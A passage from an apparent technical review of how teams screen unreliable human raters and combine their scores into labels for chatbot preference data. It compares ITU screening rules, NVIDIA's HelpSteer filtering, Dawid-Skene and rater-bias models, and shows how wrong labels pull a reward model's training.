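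*Adversarial Stress Testing of Outlier Detection in Subjective Image Quality Assessment* (Saupe, 2025) tested these rules on 250 simulated experiments. Each had 30 reliable raters scoring 20 images on a five-point scale, with biases and random errors modelled on real ratings. Saupe then added five attackers and used a search algorithm to choose the ratings that would push the final scores as far as possible from the true ones. The table includes the correlation rule in BT.500, which removes raters whose correlation is more than one standard deviation below the average. It also includes a simple rule of Saupe's own, which removes raters whose ratings are, on average, more than one standard deviation from the item's mean.

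| Rule | Attackers missed | Reliable raters removed | Typical error in the final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 100% | 0% | 0.37 |
| BT.500 counting rule | 100% | 2% | 0.37 |
| BT.500 correlation rule | 97% | 23% | 0.43 |
| P.910 repeated correlation rule | 39% | 93% | 1.58 |
| Saupe's average distance rule | 48% | 5% | 0.21 |

Without attackers, simple averaging gave an error of about 0.12. None of the three ITU rules improved on this, and the repeated rule did much worse because it removed nearly all the reliable raters. Saupe points out that ITU chose the 0.75 threshold for entertainment videos and that a lower one might work better for images. Unless correlations are high throughout the panel, the threshold in the BT.500 correlation rule depends on the panel's own average, so the rule will usually remove somebody, however good the raters are.

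This tested the worst case, with attackers who coordinated far better than tired or careless people would. The panels of 35 were also larger than ITU recommends for the counting rule. When Saupe instead added five people who clicked at random, the errors were much smaller, at 0.14 for the counting rule and 0.13 for the BT.500 correlation rule. The repeated rule still did worst, at 0.29.

The simulation also assumes that each image has one true quality, which all reliable raters perceive with some bias and noise. That is reasonable for blurred photographs, but much less so for chatbot responses, where the panel may contain people who want different things. The column for reliable raters removed therefore gives no idea of how often these rules would remove a minority with its own consistent view. Saupe's rule might well do so, since anyone who regularly disagrees with the majority will have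 a large average distance. (A large minority is safer, because its members hide one another just as bad raters do.)

Eichel and Schulte im Walde (2024), in *A Dataset for Physical and Abstract Plausibility and Sources of Human Disagreement*, ran into this difficulty with real raters. They asked online workers whether short descriptions of events, such as "law prohibits discrimination", were plausible. Half of the 2,160 events came from Wikipedia sentences and half from shuffling the words of such events. Each batch of 24 included one extra check item with an obvious answer, and the researchers discarded all the work of anyone who failed a check. They then removed workers who:

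- had rated fewer than ten events;
- disagreed with the presumed label "plausible" on more than 75% of the Wikipedia events they rated;
- had an average overlap of 0.4 or less with other workers' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

After a final rule that kept only events with at least eight ratings, 15,571 of the 21,317 ratings remained, a loss of 27%. The researchers wanted to preserve genuine disagreement, but the overlap rule removes people simply for being unlike the others, and the 75% rule treats the original label as correct. A sentence that makes sense in an encyclopedia can look odd once cut to three words, so a strict reader could fail the 75% rule without being careless.

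Check items avoid some of this if any careful person would give the same answer, but they can still be too harsh. If each batch contains one check and a single failure is enough for removal, a careful worker who fails 2% of checks has about a one in three chance of being removed within twenty batches.

When screening removes many people, a team can follow NTIA's *subject screening*, a guide from the US government's telecommunications agency. It recommends analysing the data with and without the screened raters, mentioning any conclusions that conflict, and reporting exactly why each person was removed. Some statistical models, such as the one in *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements* (2016), avoid having to either keep or remove each rater by estimating the rater's bias and inconsistency together with the ambiguity of the material.

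### Repeating items

Having a rater judge the same item twice can help distinguish a random clicker from someone with unusual tastes, which comparing their ratings with other people's cannot do. Someone who prefers short answers will probably choose the short one again, while a random clicker will repeat their choice between two responses only about half the time.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend making 5–8% of each rater's items repeats, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session, so that raters don't just remember their first answer. Each rater needs at least 15 to 20 repeats. On a 100-point scale, they treat a gap of up to 15 points between the two answers as consistent, 16 to 30 as marginal and more than 30 as inconsistent. On a five-point scale, a gap of one point is consistent and three or more is inconsistent. A team can also set its own threshold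 by repeating some items with obvious answers and measuring how much attentive raters vary.

These thresholds are easier to pass by chance than they seem. Someone choosing at random on a five-point scale will land within one point of their first answer 52% of the time. The team therefore has to check each rater over many repeats, and will still misjudge some of them. If raters see 16 repeated comparisons and must give the same answer on at least 12, about 4% of those who click at random will pass, and about 8% of careful raters who repeat their choice 85% of the time will fail.

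*Large-Scale Study of Perceptual Video Quality* used far fewer repeats. Each person saw four videos twice, and about 99% of people were consistent on at least half of them. That is reassuring about the panel as a whole but is weak evidence about any one person. The study also applied a BT.500 screening rule, which removed only 23 people, or 0.5%.

Repeated comparisons should swap the positions of the two responses. Otherwise a person who always clicks the left-hand one will look perfectly consistent. It is also worth giving several raters the same repeats, because the pattern then helps to locate the problem:

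- If one person keeps changing their answers on items that others answer steadily, the trouble is probably with the rater.
- If many people change their answers on the same item, the trouble is probably with the item, which may be unratable or simply not something people have a view about.
- If people stick to their own answers but differ from one another, the disagreement is probably real.

A steady answer can still come from a misunderstanding. Someone who has reversed the scale will reverse it again the second time.

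### What the PRISM repeats show

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, the public dataset of conversations rated out of 100. They found 683 pairs of similar exchanges that the same person had rated, and in 136 of them (20%) the two scores differed by 15 points or more. Only 65 of those 136 pairs had the same response. In most of the others, the prompt was identical but the chatbot's response was different, so the rater may have had good reason to score them differently.

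The paper's appendix gives a much higher rate at the same level of similarity, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%), and does not explain the difference. Neither figure measures how often people contradict themselves about identical content, because the paper does not give the number of identical exchanges that received similar scores.

The cleanest evidence comes from 44 cases in which the prompt, the response and the chatbot were all the same. Here the scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers sorted the cases into four classes:

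- 25 (57%) were non-attitudes, like the three scores for "Hello". Another person gave an accurate answer about burying a geocache 89 and later 15.
- 14 (32%) were "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
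- 4 (9%) were "measurement artifacts", such as a 47 and a 1 for a reply that merely repeated the prompt.
- 1 (2%) was a genuine preference that had not settled, about whether a chatbot should agree with a political statement.

The differences in score are real, but the classes are interpretations. The researchers assigned them largely by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. They classed all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, along with seven of the eight factual cases and none of the rest. They present this pattern as support for the classes, but it nearly restates the rule they used to assign them. They also note that they cannot observe what a rater was thinking, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable preference can produce identical scores.

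### Are lenient raters less consistent?

The paper analyzes PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers first compared each person's ratings of prompts with similar meanings. On three pairs that they judged equivalent, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one request for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. Wording clearly matters, though a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. The panel as a whole also rated one of the reactor prompts 15 points more harmful than the other, so many raters may have seen a difference that the researcher did not.

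The researchers then calculated an "inconsistency ratio" for each rater. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much a person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 0 means the person rated everything in a theme alike, and a ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference.

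The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average, and the correlation between the ratio and a rater's mean harm score was −0.65. The paper also reports that filtering out the least consistent raters flipped the majority label, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistent raters really are more permissive, including their ratings would make the harm scores in a chatbot's training data too low.

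Another possible explanation is that strict raters look consistent merely because they score so many prompts near 100. The ratio partly guards against this. Someone who picks random scores between 90 and 100 has little variation within themes, but equally little overall, and so gets a ratio of about 1. The problem remains when a rater uses the top of the scale for everything harmful and the bottom for everything else.

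Suppose a dataset has 20 prompts. Each of three themes has three severe prompts and two moderate ones, and the other five prompts are harmless and belong to no theme. A strict rater gives 100 to every severe or moderate prompt and 0 to the harmless ones. A lenient rater gives 100 to the severe prompts only and 0 to the rest.

| | Mean harm score | Variance within each theme | Expected variance in random sets | Inconsistency ratio |
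|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 75 | 0 | 1,974 | 0 |
| Lenient rater | 45 | 3,000 | 2,605 | 1.15 |

Both raters would give the same answers if asked again, but the lenient one gets the worse ratio because they distinguish severe prompts from moderate ones. With a different mix of prompts, a very lenient rater could also look consistent by giving almost everything 0. So strictness alone can produce the pattern Ghafouri and colleagues found, although the example doesn't prove that it did.

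Another reason for caution is that, in their own statistical model of the ratio, differences between themes accounted for more than four times as much variance as differences between people. Much of the ratio therefore seems to depend on which prompts a theme contains. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of it, and the raters did not fall into separate good and bad groups, so there is no natural cutoff. A direct test would be to have the same people rate the same prompts again and check whether the lenient ones change their answers more.

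The headline figures also need careful reading. The 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves of the panel, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. The 18.6% figure for flipped labels is ambiguous. The appendix describes a simulation with five raters per prompt, in which 17 labels changed when the raters came only from the more consistent half and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. If 18.6% refers to the 17, the dataset would have about 91 prompts. If it refers to all 28, the dataset would have about 150, and filtering out the less consistent raters alone would have flipped about 11% of the labels. Some labels would also change between any two random panels of five, but the paper doesn't report how many.

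Ghafouri and colleagues write that it "remains an open empirical question" whether filtering or weighting by their measures improves reward models.

### Asking for reasons

Some disagreements remain after all of these checks because raters are answering different questions. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Each will be consistent, and their ratings will seem to reflect different values when the cause is a vague word. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they interpret the criteria, as part of a thorough check that adds at least 50% to the cost of collecting the ratings.

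For an individual item, one neutral question is often enough, such as "What decided your rating?" The team should ask everyone who rated the item, because if only outliers have to explain themselves, raters will soon learn that agreeing is less work.

Raters' reasons are not always reliable, since people can invent a sensible one for a rating they gave without thinking, but someone else can verify some of them. If Rater 5 answers that the tides response describes most coasts as having only one high tide a day, the team can reread the response to check. "I didn't like the tone" is harder to confirm, but if Rater 5 gives the same reason for other low scores and repeats those scores later, the team has found a preference and should not treat it as an error.

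## Combining ratings into a label when some are outliers

Few teams can investigate every odd rating, so some outliers will remain when the team combines the ratings into labels. How much they distort a label depends on the method. The tides response received 4, 4, 5, 4 and 1, which gives a mean of 3.6. The median, the middle rating when all five are in order, is 4. A trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest ratings and averages the rest, which also gives 4.

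Statisticians measure resistance to outliers by the breakdown point, the share of bad ratings an average can tolerate before they can move it to any value. The mean's breakdown point is zero, because a single large enough rating can move it any distance. With five ratings, the trimmed mean can tolerate one bad rating (20%) and the median two (40%). The median's breakdown point approaches 50% as the number of ratings grows.

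On a five-point scale, changing one of five ratings moves the mean by at most 0.8 points. A code that isn't a rating can distort the mean much more. NVIDIA's preference data use −100 for "Neither response is valid", and Wang and colleagues excluded it before averaging. If someone reused the raw ratings without excluding it, the mean of 2, 2 and −100 would be −32, on a scale where the lowest rating is −3, while the median would still be 2.

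The median's resistance to outliers is a disadvantage when the outlier is correct. If Rater 5 was the one who spotted a real error, the median is further from the right label than the mean is.

### Items that no average describes

The necklace response received 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5. The table compares the averages for both responses and adds NVIDIA's rule of keeping the three closest ratings.

| Method | Tides (4, 4, 5, 4, 1) | Necklaces (1, 1, 5, 5, 5) | Bad ratings out of five it can bear |
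|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | 4 | 3.67 | 1 |
| Median | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Three closest, averaged | 4 | 5 | 2 |

The three resistant methods agree on the tides, but the labels for the necklaces range from 3.4 to 5. The median is also fragile here. If one person who gave a 5 had given a 1, the median would have dropped from 5 to 1, and the mean only from 3.4 to 2.6. An accurate description needs at least two facts: 60% of the raters loved the response, and 40% thought it useless.

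A mean rating can hide disagreement between raters, as it often does in psychologists' labels for how concrete words are. People rate each word from 1, for something nobody can see or touch, to 5, for something like an apple, and the word's label is its mean rating. One widely used set covers 40,000 English words, with about 25 raters for each. Pollock (2017), in *Statistical and methodological problems with concreteness and other semantic variables*, compared the means with the standard deviations. If everyone gives a word 3, its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 0. If half give it 1 and half give it 5, the mean is still 3 but the standard deviation is 2. Among 14,592 nouns, only a handful had a mean near 3 and a standard deviation even slightly below 1, so nearly every label in the middle of the scale came from disagreement.

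Pollock's example is the word "deed". Some raters may think of a document that proves who owns a house, and others of a heroic act. A sentence around the word would probably settle most of the disagreement, so the trouble lies with the item. (A high standard deviation does not prove that raters split into two camps. People clicking at random would produce a mean near 3 and a standard deviation of about 1.4. But Pollock found that raters tended to avoid 3, which points to opposed readings.)

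Such labels can mislead their users. Psychologists had often reported that people process concrete words more easily than abstract ones. Pollock looked up the ratings of the words from 12 experiments, and in every experiment the ratings of the "abstract" words had an average standard deviation above 1. The researchers had mostly compared words that raters agreed were concrete with words that raters disagreed about. Pollock then repeated some memory experiments using words that raters agreed on more. Two found no advantage for concrete words, and a third, with an extra control, did find one. Munoz-Rubke, Kafadar and James (2017), in *A new statistical model for analyzing rating scale data*, add that outliers can badly distort a word's mean, and that means can suggest differences between words where none may exist.

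A chatbot response with a helpfulness label of 3 has the same ambiguity. A standard deviation stored next to the label shows whether raters were divided, but it can't distinguish a mediocre response from an unratable one.

### NVIDIA's three-closest rule

In 2024, NVIDIA's team handled the comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference much as it had handled the scores in HelpSteer2. Three to five raters compared each pair on the scale from −3 to +3, and the team then took five steps:

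1. Discard every "Neither response is valid" answer.
2. Keep the three ratings that are closest together.
3. Remove the item if those three still differ by more than 2 points.
4. Average the three and round to the nearest whole number.
5. Leave items with a label of 0 out of the reward model's training data.

Wang and colleagues give the example of an item rated −3, −1, 2 and 3. Its three closest ratings, −1, 2 and 3, span 4 points, so it is discarded. Ratings of −1, −1 and 1 pass the spread test, but their mean of −0.33 rounds to 0, so the item is kept for analysis but not used in training. Step 3 removed 10% of the items and step 5 removed 22% of the remainder, leaving 7,118 preference pairs.

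Kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw ratings to 0.843 after step 3 and 0.878 after step 5. The team took the increase as evidence that removing outliers effectively improves agreement.

HelpSteer3-Preference applied nearly the same procedure in 2025 to a dataset more than four times as large. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.890 and attribute it to strict recruitment, the removal of under-performing raters, and the filtering. They list it beside the earlier dataset's 0.878, which excludes items labeled 0, although the 0.890 includes them. The earlier dataset's kappa with those items included, 0.843, is probably the fairer comparison.

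Kappa also depends on how widely raters spread their ratings across the scale. In HelpSteer3-Preference, it was 0.896 for the general comparisons and 0.857 for the multilingual ones, though the multilingual raters probably disagreed by about as much as the others. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations puts the average squared gap between two kept ratings at about 0.9 in both sets. The multilingual kappa is probably lower because those labels clustered nearer the middle of the scale, which raises the chance agreement that kappa subtracts. They clustered there perhaps because a different company supplied and trained the raters, or because the prompts were easier.

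The two datasets differ most in how they treat "Neither response is valid". Suppose five raters answer 2, 2, 1, "neither" and "neither". The 2024 procedure drops the last two answers, averages the others to 1.67 and records that the second response is better. The label doesn't show that two of the five raters considered neither response valid. The 2025 procedure deletes the whole item, and would do so even if only one rater had answered "neither".

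The stricter rule keeps such pairs from passing as clear preferences, but it gives every rater a veto. If raters choose "neither" by mistake 2% of the time, the rule will wrongly delete about 6% of perfectly good pairs with three raters and nearly 10% of those with five, so collecting more ratings loses more items. It also fits oddly with the rest of the procedure, in which a lone −3 among four positive ratings has no effect at all. (What a dataset loses when a team deletes items is a separate matter, which comes up later.)

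### How much of the agreement comes from the rule

As in HelpSteer2, part of this agreement comes from the filtering itself. We can use the filtering rule to estimate roughly how much, although neither paper includes this calculation.

If five people rate a pair −2, −2, −2, 2 and 2, three think the first response is better and two think the second is. The mean is −0.4, which would round to 0 and keep the pair out of training. The three-closest rule keeps only the three −2 ratings, so the pair enters the data as −2, as if all five people had agreed. The training method that gave Wang and colleagues their best results in 2024 multiplies the penalty for each pair by the strength of the preference. This split pair would therefore count twice as much as a pair where all five people rated the same response slightly better.

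Now suppose that every rater picks one of the six points at random without reading the responses. All three ratings fall on the same side of zero one time in four, and they then always pass because they are within 2 points of each other. A few other combinations, such as −1, −1 and 1, also pass. In total, 60 of the 216 possible combinations pass, or 28%.

With four random raters, the rule can keep any three of the ratings, and 67% of items pass. With five, every item passes however badly the raters disagree, because at least three of the five ratings must fall on the same side of zero. If a team paid for five ratings per item to get better labels, the spread test would no longer remove any items.

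The surviving random ratings also look impressive. With three raters per item, the ones that pass the spread test have a kappa of 0.83, and dropping the zeros raises it to 0.86. With four or five raters it would be higher, since the rule picks the closest three. (These figures count −1 and +1 as two points apart. If the software counts them as neighbouring steps, they are 0.76 and 0.77.)

Dropping the zeros removes the last visible disagreement about direction. Three ratings within 2 points of one another can fall on both sides of zero only if they include both −1 and +1, and any such set rounds to 0. After step 5, all the ratings that remain for a pair therefore favour the same response, even if some of the discarded ratings favoured the other.

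NVIDIA's raters were certainly not choosing ratings at random. The raw kappa of 0.489 shows moderate agreement, and only 10% of items failed the spread test, whereas 72% would have failed if three raters had rated each item at random. Both figures are more informative than the final kappa, but the 10% is hard to interpret without knowing how many items had five ratings and so could not fail.

The rule handles isolated outliers well, but it has a weakness that the breakdown point does not show. Suppose three careful raters score a response 2, 4 and 5 on the five-point helpfulness scale, and two careless ones both give it 1. The closest three ratings are 1, 1 and 2, so the label is their average, 1.33, which is lower than any careful rating. This happens because the two careless ratings agree with each other and one careful rating is close to them. The mean of all five ratings is 2.6, and the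 median is 2, which is at least within the range of the careful ratings.

The three-closest rule also always discards the rating of a single expert who disagrees sharply with the other raters. For example, four people may slightly prefer a program that looks tidy, while the fifth runs it and finds that it deletes the user's files.

### Estimating each rater's error rates

These methods treat raters as interchangeable. If the dataset records who gave each rating, a team can use a person's record on other items to decide how much weight to give them on this one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, devised the classic method for patient records, where observers make mistakes and the true answer may never become available. It works by going back and forth between two estimates:

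1. Guess the true answer for each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Use the guesses to draw up an error table for each rater. The table gives the chance that the rater chooses each option when the true answer is A, when it is B, and so on.
3. Use the error tables to recalculate the probability of each true answer for every item, also taking into account how common each answer is.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

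Suppose A and B are equally common. Rater 1 is right 90% of the time, and Raters 2 and 3 are right 60% of the time. Rater 1 chooses A and the other two choose B. If A is the true answer, the probability of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is the true answer, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. A is therefore four times as likely as B, with a probability of 80%, although the majority chose B.

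A rater who is right half the time has no effect on the label, because their vote multiplies both products by the same number. A rater who is right 10% of the time, perhaps because they reversed the scale, is as useful as one who is right 90% of the time, because each of their votes is good evidence for the opposite answer. The error table can also capture habits, such as choosing "tie" to avoid committing to either response.

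Dawid–Skene's advantage over a majority vote is greatest when a few raters are good and most are guessing. In *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, Gao and Zhou (2013) analyse a crowd in which some people always answer correctly and the rest choose at random. If ten of a hundred raters are experts, a majority vote gets about 15% of two-way questions wrong, and with far fewer experts it is hardly better than guessing. Dawid–Skene can identify the experts because they keep agreeing with one another, and its error rate shrinks exponentially as the crowd grows.

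That example has far more ratings per item than any preference dataset. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with more typical numbers, in which three, five or seven simulated raters vote on whether a product belongs in a category. Dawid–Skene recovered the true answer six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote. The gain was about half as large without adversarial raters, and rose to 8.7 to 10.8 points when raters missed correct matches more often than they accepted false ones. The conditions suited Dawid–Skene because the votes were independent and every question had a true answer.

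### When Dawid–Skene fails

Dawid–Skene's weakness here is that it gives each rater a single error table for all subjects. In a second example from Gao and Zhou, there are two types of item, one much rarer than the other. Half the raters are right 80% of the time on the common type and guess on the rare type, and the other half are the reverse. Dawid–Skene estimates each rater's accuracy mainly from the common items, so it gives most weight to the people who know that subject, even on the rare items where they are guessing. With 10,000 items, of which 100 are rare, Gao and Zhou's result implies at least a 30% chance of 12 or more wrong labels, even with many raters. A majority vote does better because it still counts the people who know the rare subject. A team that pools programming questions with general chat could easily have this problem, and should probably fit the method to each subject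 separately.

The method also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three AI judges, two of which share much of their training data and tend to make the same mistakes. In this example, assuming independence leads to the wrong label even when the estimate of each judge's accuracy is exactly right.

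Treating copied votes as independent can change the label. Suppose one judge with 80% accuracy chooses A, and two with 70% accuracy choose B. If the votes are independent, B has a 58% probability of being correct. If the second B is only a copy of the first, A has a 63% probability of being correct. People's ratings can also be copies in this sense, when they consult the same chatbot or share a trainer who misread the guidelines.

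Dawid–Skene is also a poor fit for scores on a scale because it treats 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 as separate categories and doesn't account for 4 being closer to 5 than to 1. According to *AGORA* (2026), a study of how to combine scores from AI judges, the method is misspecified when quality is continuous, and more items will not necessarily make it more accurate than a plain mean.

The calculation can also settle on a poor solution, depending on where it starts. When raters choose between two answers, reversing every true answer and every rater's error table fits the votes equally well. Gao and Zhou choose the version in which the average rater is right more than half the time, which will be the wrong choice if most raters have misunderstood the question.

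For preference data, the most serious problem is the assumption that a true answer exists. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that standard methods treat disagreement as noise around one fixed preference, which enough ratings would reveal. This assumption fails for people who consistently prefer short answers in a crowd that prefers long ones. Dawid–Skene will assign them high error rates and reduce their influence on every other item. The assumption also fails for an unratable item, unless raters had a "cannot rate" option that the method can treat as a separate category. Without that option, if five people guess the same answer, the method will give that answer a high probability of being true.

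### Dawid–Skene on preference data

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied Dawid–Skene to two real preference datasets, with "tie" as a third possible answer. The datasets were MultiPref, with 10,461 pairs and 227 raters, and a version of HelpSteer2 that kept the pairs on which raters disagreed, with 11,824 pairs. Dawid–Skene labeled 29% of MultiPref pairs and 32% of HelpSteer2 pairs as ties, compared with 12% in each dataset when every rater's answer was averaged with equal weight. The team left all ties out of training.

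They then trained small language models on the remaining pairs and scored each model by how often an AI judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model, adjusting for length. On MultiPref, a version of Llama 3 scored 35.6% with the ordinary labels and 37.5% with the Dawid–Skene labels. Giving more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed raised the score to 38.3%, but the same idea without the Dawid–Skene labels gave only 35.8%.

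The new labels seem to have helped, but it is less clear why. The method changed some labels, but it also counted more than twice as many pairs as ties and removed them, and removing doubtful pairs might have been enough. The researchers tested this by removing the pairs raters said they were least confident about, which gave 36.1%. That suggests the new labels did more than a simple filter would. Some of the extra ties were probably pairs on which people had strong, opposite views, rather than close calls.

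Some of the error tables were based on very few ratings. In MultiPref, most raters had reliability scores between 0.5 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect. A few scored below 0.4, and Huang and colleagues found that these were mainly people who had rated very few pairs. A team that dismissed raters for low scores would have dismissed these people mainly because they were new.

The scores may also depend on which items a rater happened to receive. Huang and colleagues argue that the method won't unfairly penalize people who rate many ambiguous pairs, because it estimates the true answers and the raters' reliability together. But Gao and Zhou point out that Dawid–Skene assumes a rater performs equally well on every item with the same true answer. Calling the most ambiguous pairs ties may account for some of the differences in difficulty, but it can't account for all of them.

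HelpSteer2's public data do not identify the raters, so Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the list instead, treating the first rating of every item as one person's, the second as another's, and so on up to six. They found some systematic differences between the positions, and training on the resulting labels improved most scores. But each "rater" is almost certainly a mixture of many people, so the error tables don't describe any individual. Dataset builders could avoid this problem by publishing anonymous rater codes.

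### Estimating bias and consistency

When ratings are scores, a team can describe each rater with two numbers instead of a whole table. *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements*, by Li and Bampis, introduced such a model in 2016 for people judging the quality of videos. It treats each score as a sum:

score = quality of the video + the rater's bias + random error

The model in *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements* includes a bias term to allow for harsh or generous raters. The size of its random error depends on the rater's inconsistency and the scene's ambiguity. The most ambiguous scene, a toddler by a fountain, was already known to be hard to judge. The data include several versions of each scene, so the model has plenty of ratings for estimating ambiguity. For chatbots, a prompt with several responses could play the same role as a scene.

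*A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* leaves out ambiguity and finds the other numbers in a few repeated steps:

1. Start with the mean score of each item.
2. Calculate each rater's bias, which is the average gap between their scores and the items' scores.
3. Subtract the bias, and measure the rater's inconsistency as the standard deviation of the gaps that remain.
4. Recalculate each item's score as a weighted mean of the corrected ratings, with weights equal to one divided by the square of the rater's inconsistency.
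5. Recalculate the biases, and repeat from step 3 until the scores stop changing.

For the tides response, suppose nobody has any bias, Raters 1 to 4 have an inconsistency of 0.5, and Rater 5, who is often erratic, has an inconsistency of 2. The first four each get a weight of 4, and Rater 5 gets 0.25. The weighted mean is 4.2, close to the other four raters' mean of 4.25. If Rater 5 were as consistent as the others, all the weights would be equal and the label would go back to the plain mean of 3.6. The model therefore reduces a rater's weight because their other ratings are erratic, not because one rating is an outlier, so a normally reliable rater who objects to one response keeps full weight.

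A model that gives inconsistent raters less weight can work better than deciding whether to keep or remove each rater. In one Netflix dataset, a software fault had scrambled the scores of four viewers. The counting rule in the BT.500 standard caught only three of them, because too many of the fourth's extreme scores fell on one side. The model estimated high inconsistency for all four and so gave them little weight. When simulations scrambled more viewers' scores, the model's results changed much less than those from rater removal. The model also fitted all 22 public video datasets in the comparison better than plain means or the ITU procedures, after a penalty for its extra parameters. Video researchers have continued to use such models, as in the virtual reality study *Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of Rendered Human Avatar Videos* (2024).

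The model gave no advantage in another test by Li and Bampis, in which random scores replaced individual ratings across the whole panel. When mistakes are spread evenly, no rater's record looks less reliable than the others. A median is better suited to occasional mistakes by good raters, while the model is better suited to raters who are regularly careless.

The scores are also only relative. Adding a point to the quality of every video and subtracting a point from every rater's bias leaves all the predictions unchanged. The simple model settles this by making the biases average zero, which assumes that the panel as a whole is neither strict nor lenient. If two groups of raters never see the same items, the same problem arises between them, because we can't tell from the data whether one group was stricter or had worse items to judge. Preference projects should make sure raters' items overlap.

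Sparse ratings are another difficulty. In an example from the 2016 paper, 30 people each rate 200 videos, which gives 6,000 ratings for 280 unknowns, or about 21 per unknown. A chatbot dataset with four ratings per response has fewer than four per unknown. The model also shares a weakness of the BT.500 rule, because it counts a rater's steady preference for short answers as inconsistency.

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) offers a partial remedy for sparse ratings. It adjusts a reward model's predictions for the PRISM conversations to each of 1,394 raters, using an offset to account for how strict or generous the rater is and a slope to account for how much of the scale they use. The typical error was 25.5 points with one adjustment for everybody and 23.7 with a separate adjustment for each rater, but the separate adjustments were often unreliable for raters with few ratings.

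Raj therefore moved each person's estimates towards the average of all raters, moving less certain estimates further. The weight on a rater's own estimate is the true variance between raters divided by the sum of that variance and the estimate's error variance. This weight is a half when the two variances are equal and a quarter when the error variance is three times as large. The change reduced the typical error to 23.3 points, 8.6% lower than with the single adjustment.

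Most of the improvement came from the offsets, which reflect how generous each person was. An error of 23 points out of 100 still leaves a lot of disagreement unrelated to how people use the scale. An offset with a positive slope cannot change which of two responses scores higher, so the model still agreed with the rater on 68.3% of pairs. Raj did find that the average Bradley–Terry penalty on new pairs fell by 5.7%, mostly because of a minority of unusual raters.

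## What outliers and unreliable labels do to the trained model

Careful averaging still leaves some wrong labels in a dataset. How much harm each one does depends on the loss, the quantity that training reduces, which is usually the average penalty across all labels. At each small step of training, every label pulls the model's scores in the direction that would lower its own penalty, and the scores settle where the pulls balance.

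### How hard a wrong label pulls

With squared error, each label pulls the model's score toward it in proportion to the distance between them. Suppose a reward model learns from the five separate ratings of the tides response (4, 4, 5, 4 and 1) and currently scores it 4.25. Each 4 is 0.25 points away and the 1 is 3.25 points away, so the 1 pulls 13 times as hard as a 4. The pull has no upper limit, so a stray code of −100 would pull over 400 times as hard as a 4.

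The Bradley–Terry loss limits how strongly each label can affect the gap between two scores. The strength is one minus the probability that the model gave to the recorded winner, so it never exceeds 1. Wrong labels can still outweigh correct ones, because correct labels lose nearly all their effect once the model has learned them. For example, if response A scores 4 points more than response B, the model gives A a 98.2% chance of winning. A label that correctly names A then widens the gap with a strength of 0.018, while a label that wrongly names B narrows it with a strength of 0.98, so it takes about 55 correct labels to offset one wrong one.

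Every careful rater would agree on some pairs, such as a correct answer beside a string of gibberish. If no labels for such pairs are wrong, the gap between the two scores can keep growing for as long as training lasts. If 10% of the labels are flipped, the gap settles at ln(9), or about 2.2, where nine right labels with a pull of 0.1 each balance one wrong label with a pull of 0.9. The gap settles at about 1.4 with 20% flipped and 0.4 with 40% flipped. The better response still scores higher at any error rate below 50%, so a test that only checks which response scored higher may show little change.

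Real datasets contain such labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of about 160,000 preference pairs. In one pair, the user asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the label marked "That's a tough one" as a better reply than a paragraph of sensible advice. On average, the ten models scored the recorded winner 5.86 points lower than the other reply. At that gap, the gradient of the standard pairwise loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of 0.997, out of a maximum of 1.

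### An allowance for random answers

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, reasoning that people have a constant chance of making a mistake even when one option is far better. Their model therefore predicted each choice with a probability of 0.9 × P + 0.05, where P is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability.

This changes the pull as well as capping the penalty. At a gap of 4, a wrong label's pull falls from 0.98 to 0.24, while a right label's hardly changes, so one wrong label now offsets about 14 right ones instead of 55. A wrong label's pull peaks at about 0.63 at a gap of 1.5, then fades to 0.006 at a gap of 8, so labels that contradict the model very strongly have almost no effect on it.

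Reducing the influence of labels that strongly contradict the model is a disadvantage when the model is wrong. If it has learned to give tidy programs high scores, an expert's correct objection to one that deletes files loses its influence just as a mistaken label would. The allowance for errors is also a guess. Assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time allows for 5% wrong labels. If 10% of the labels on a clear-cut kind of pair are wrong, the score gap settles at 2.8, which is better than the 2.2 reached without the allowance but still limited by the errors.

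### Losses that correct for flipped labels

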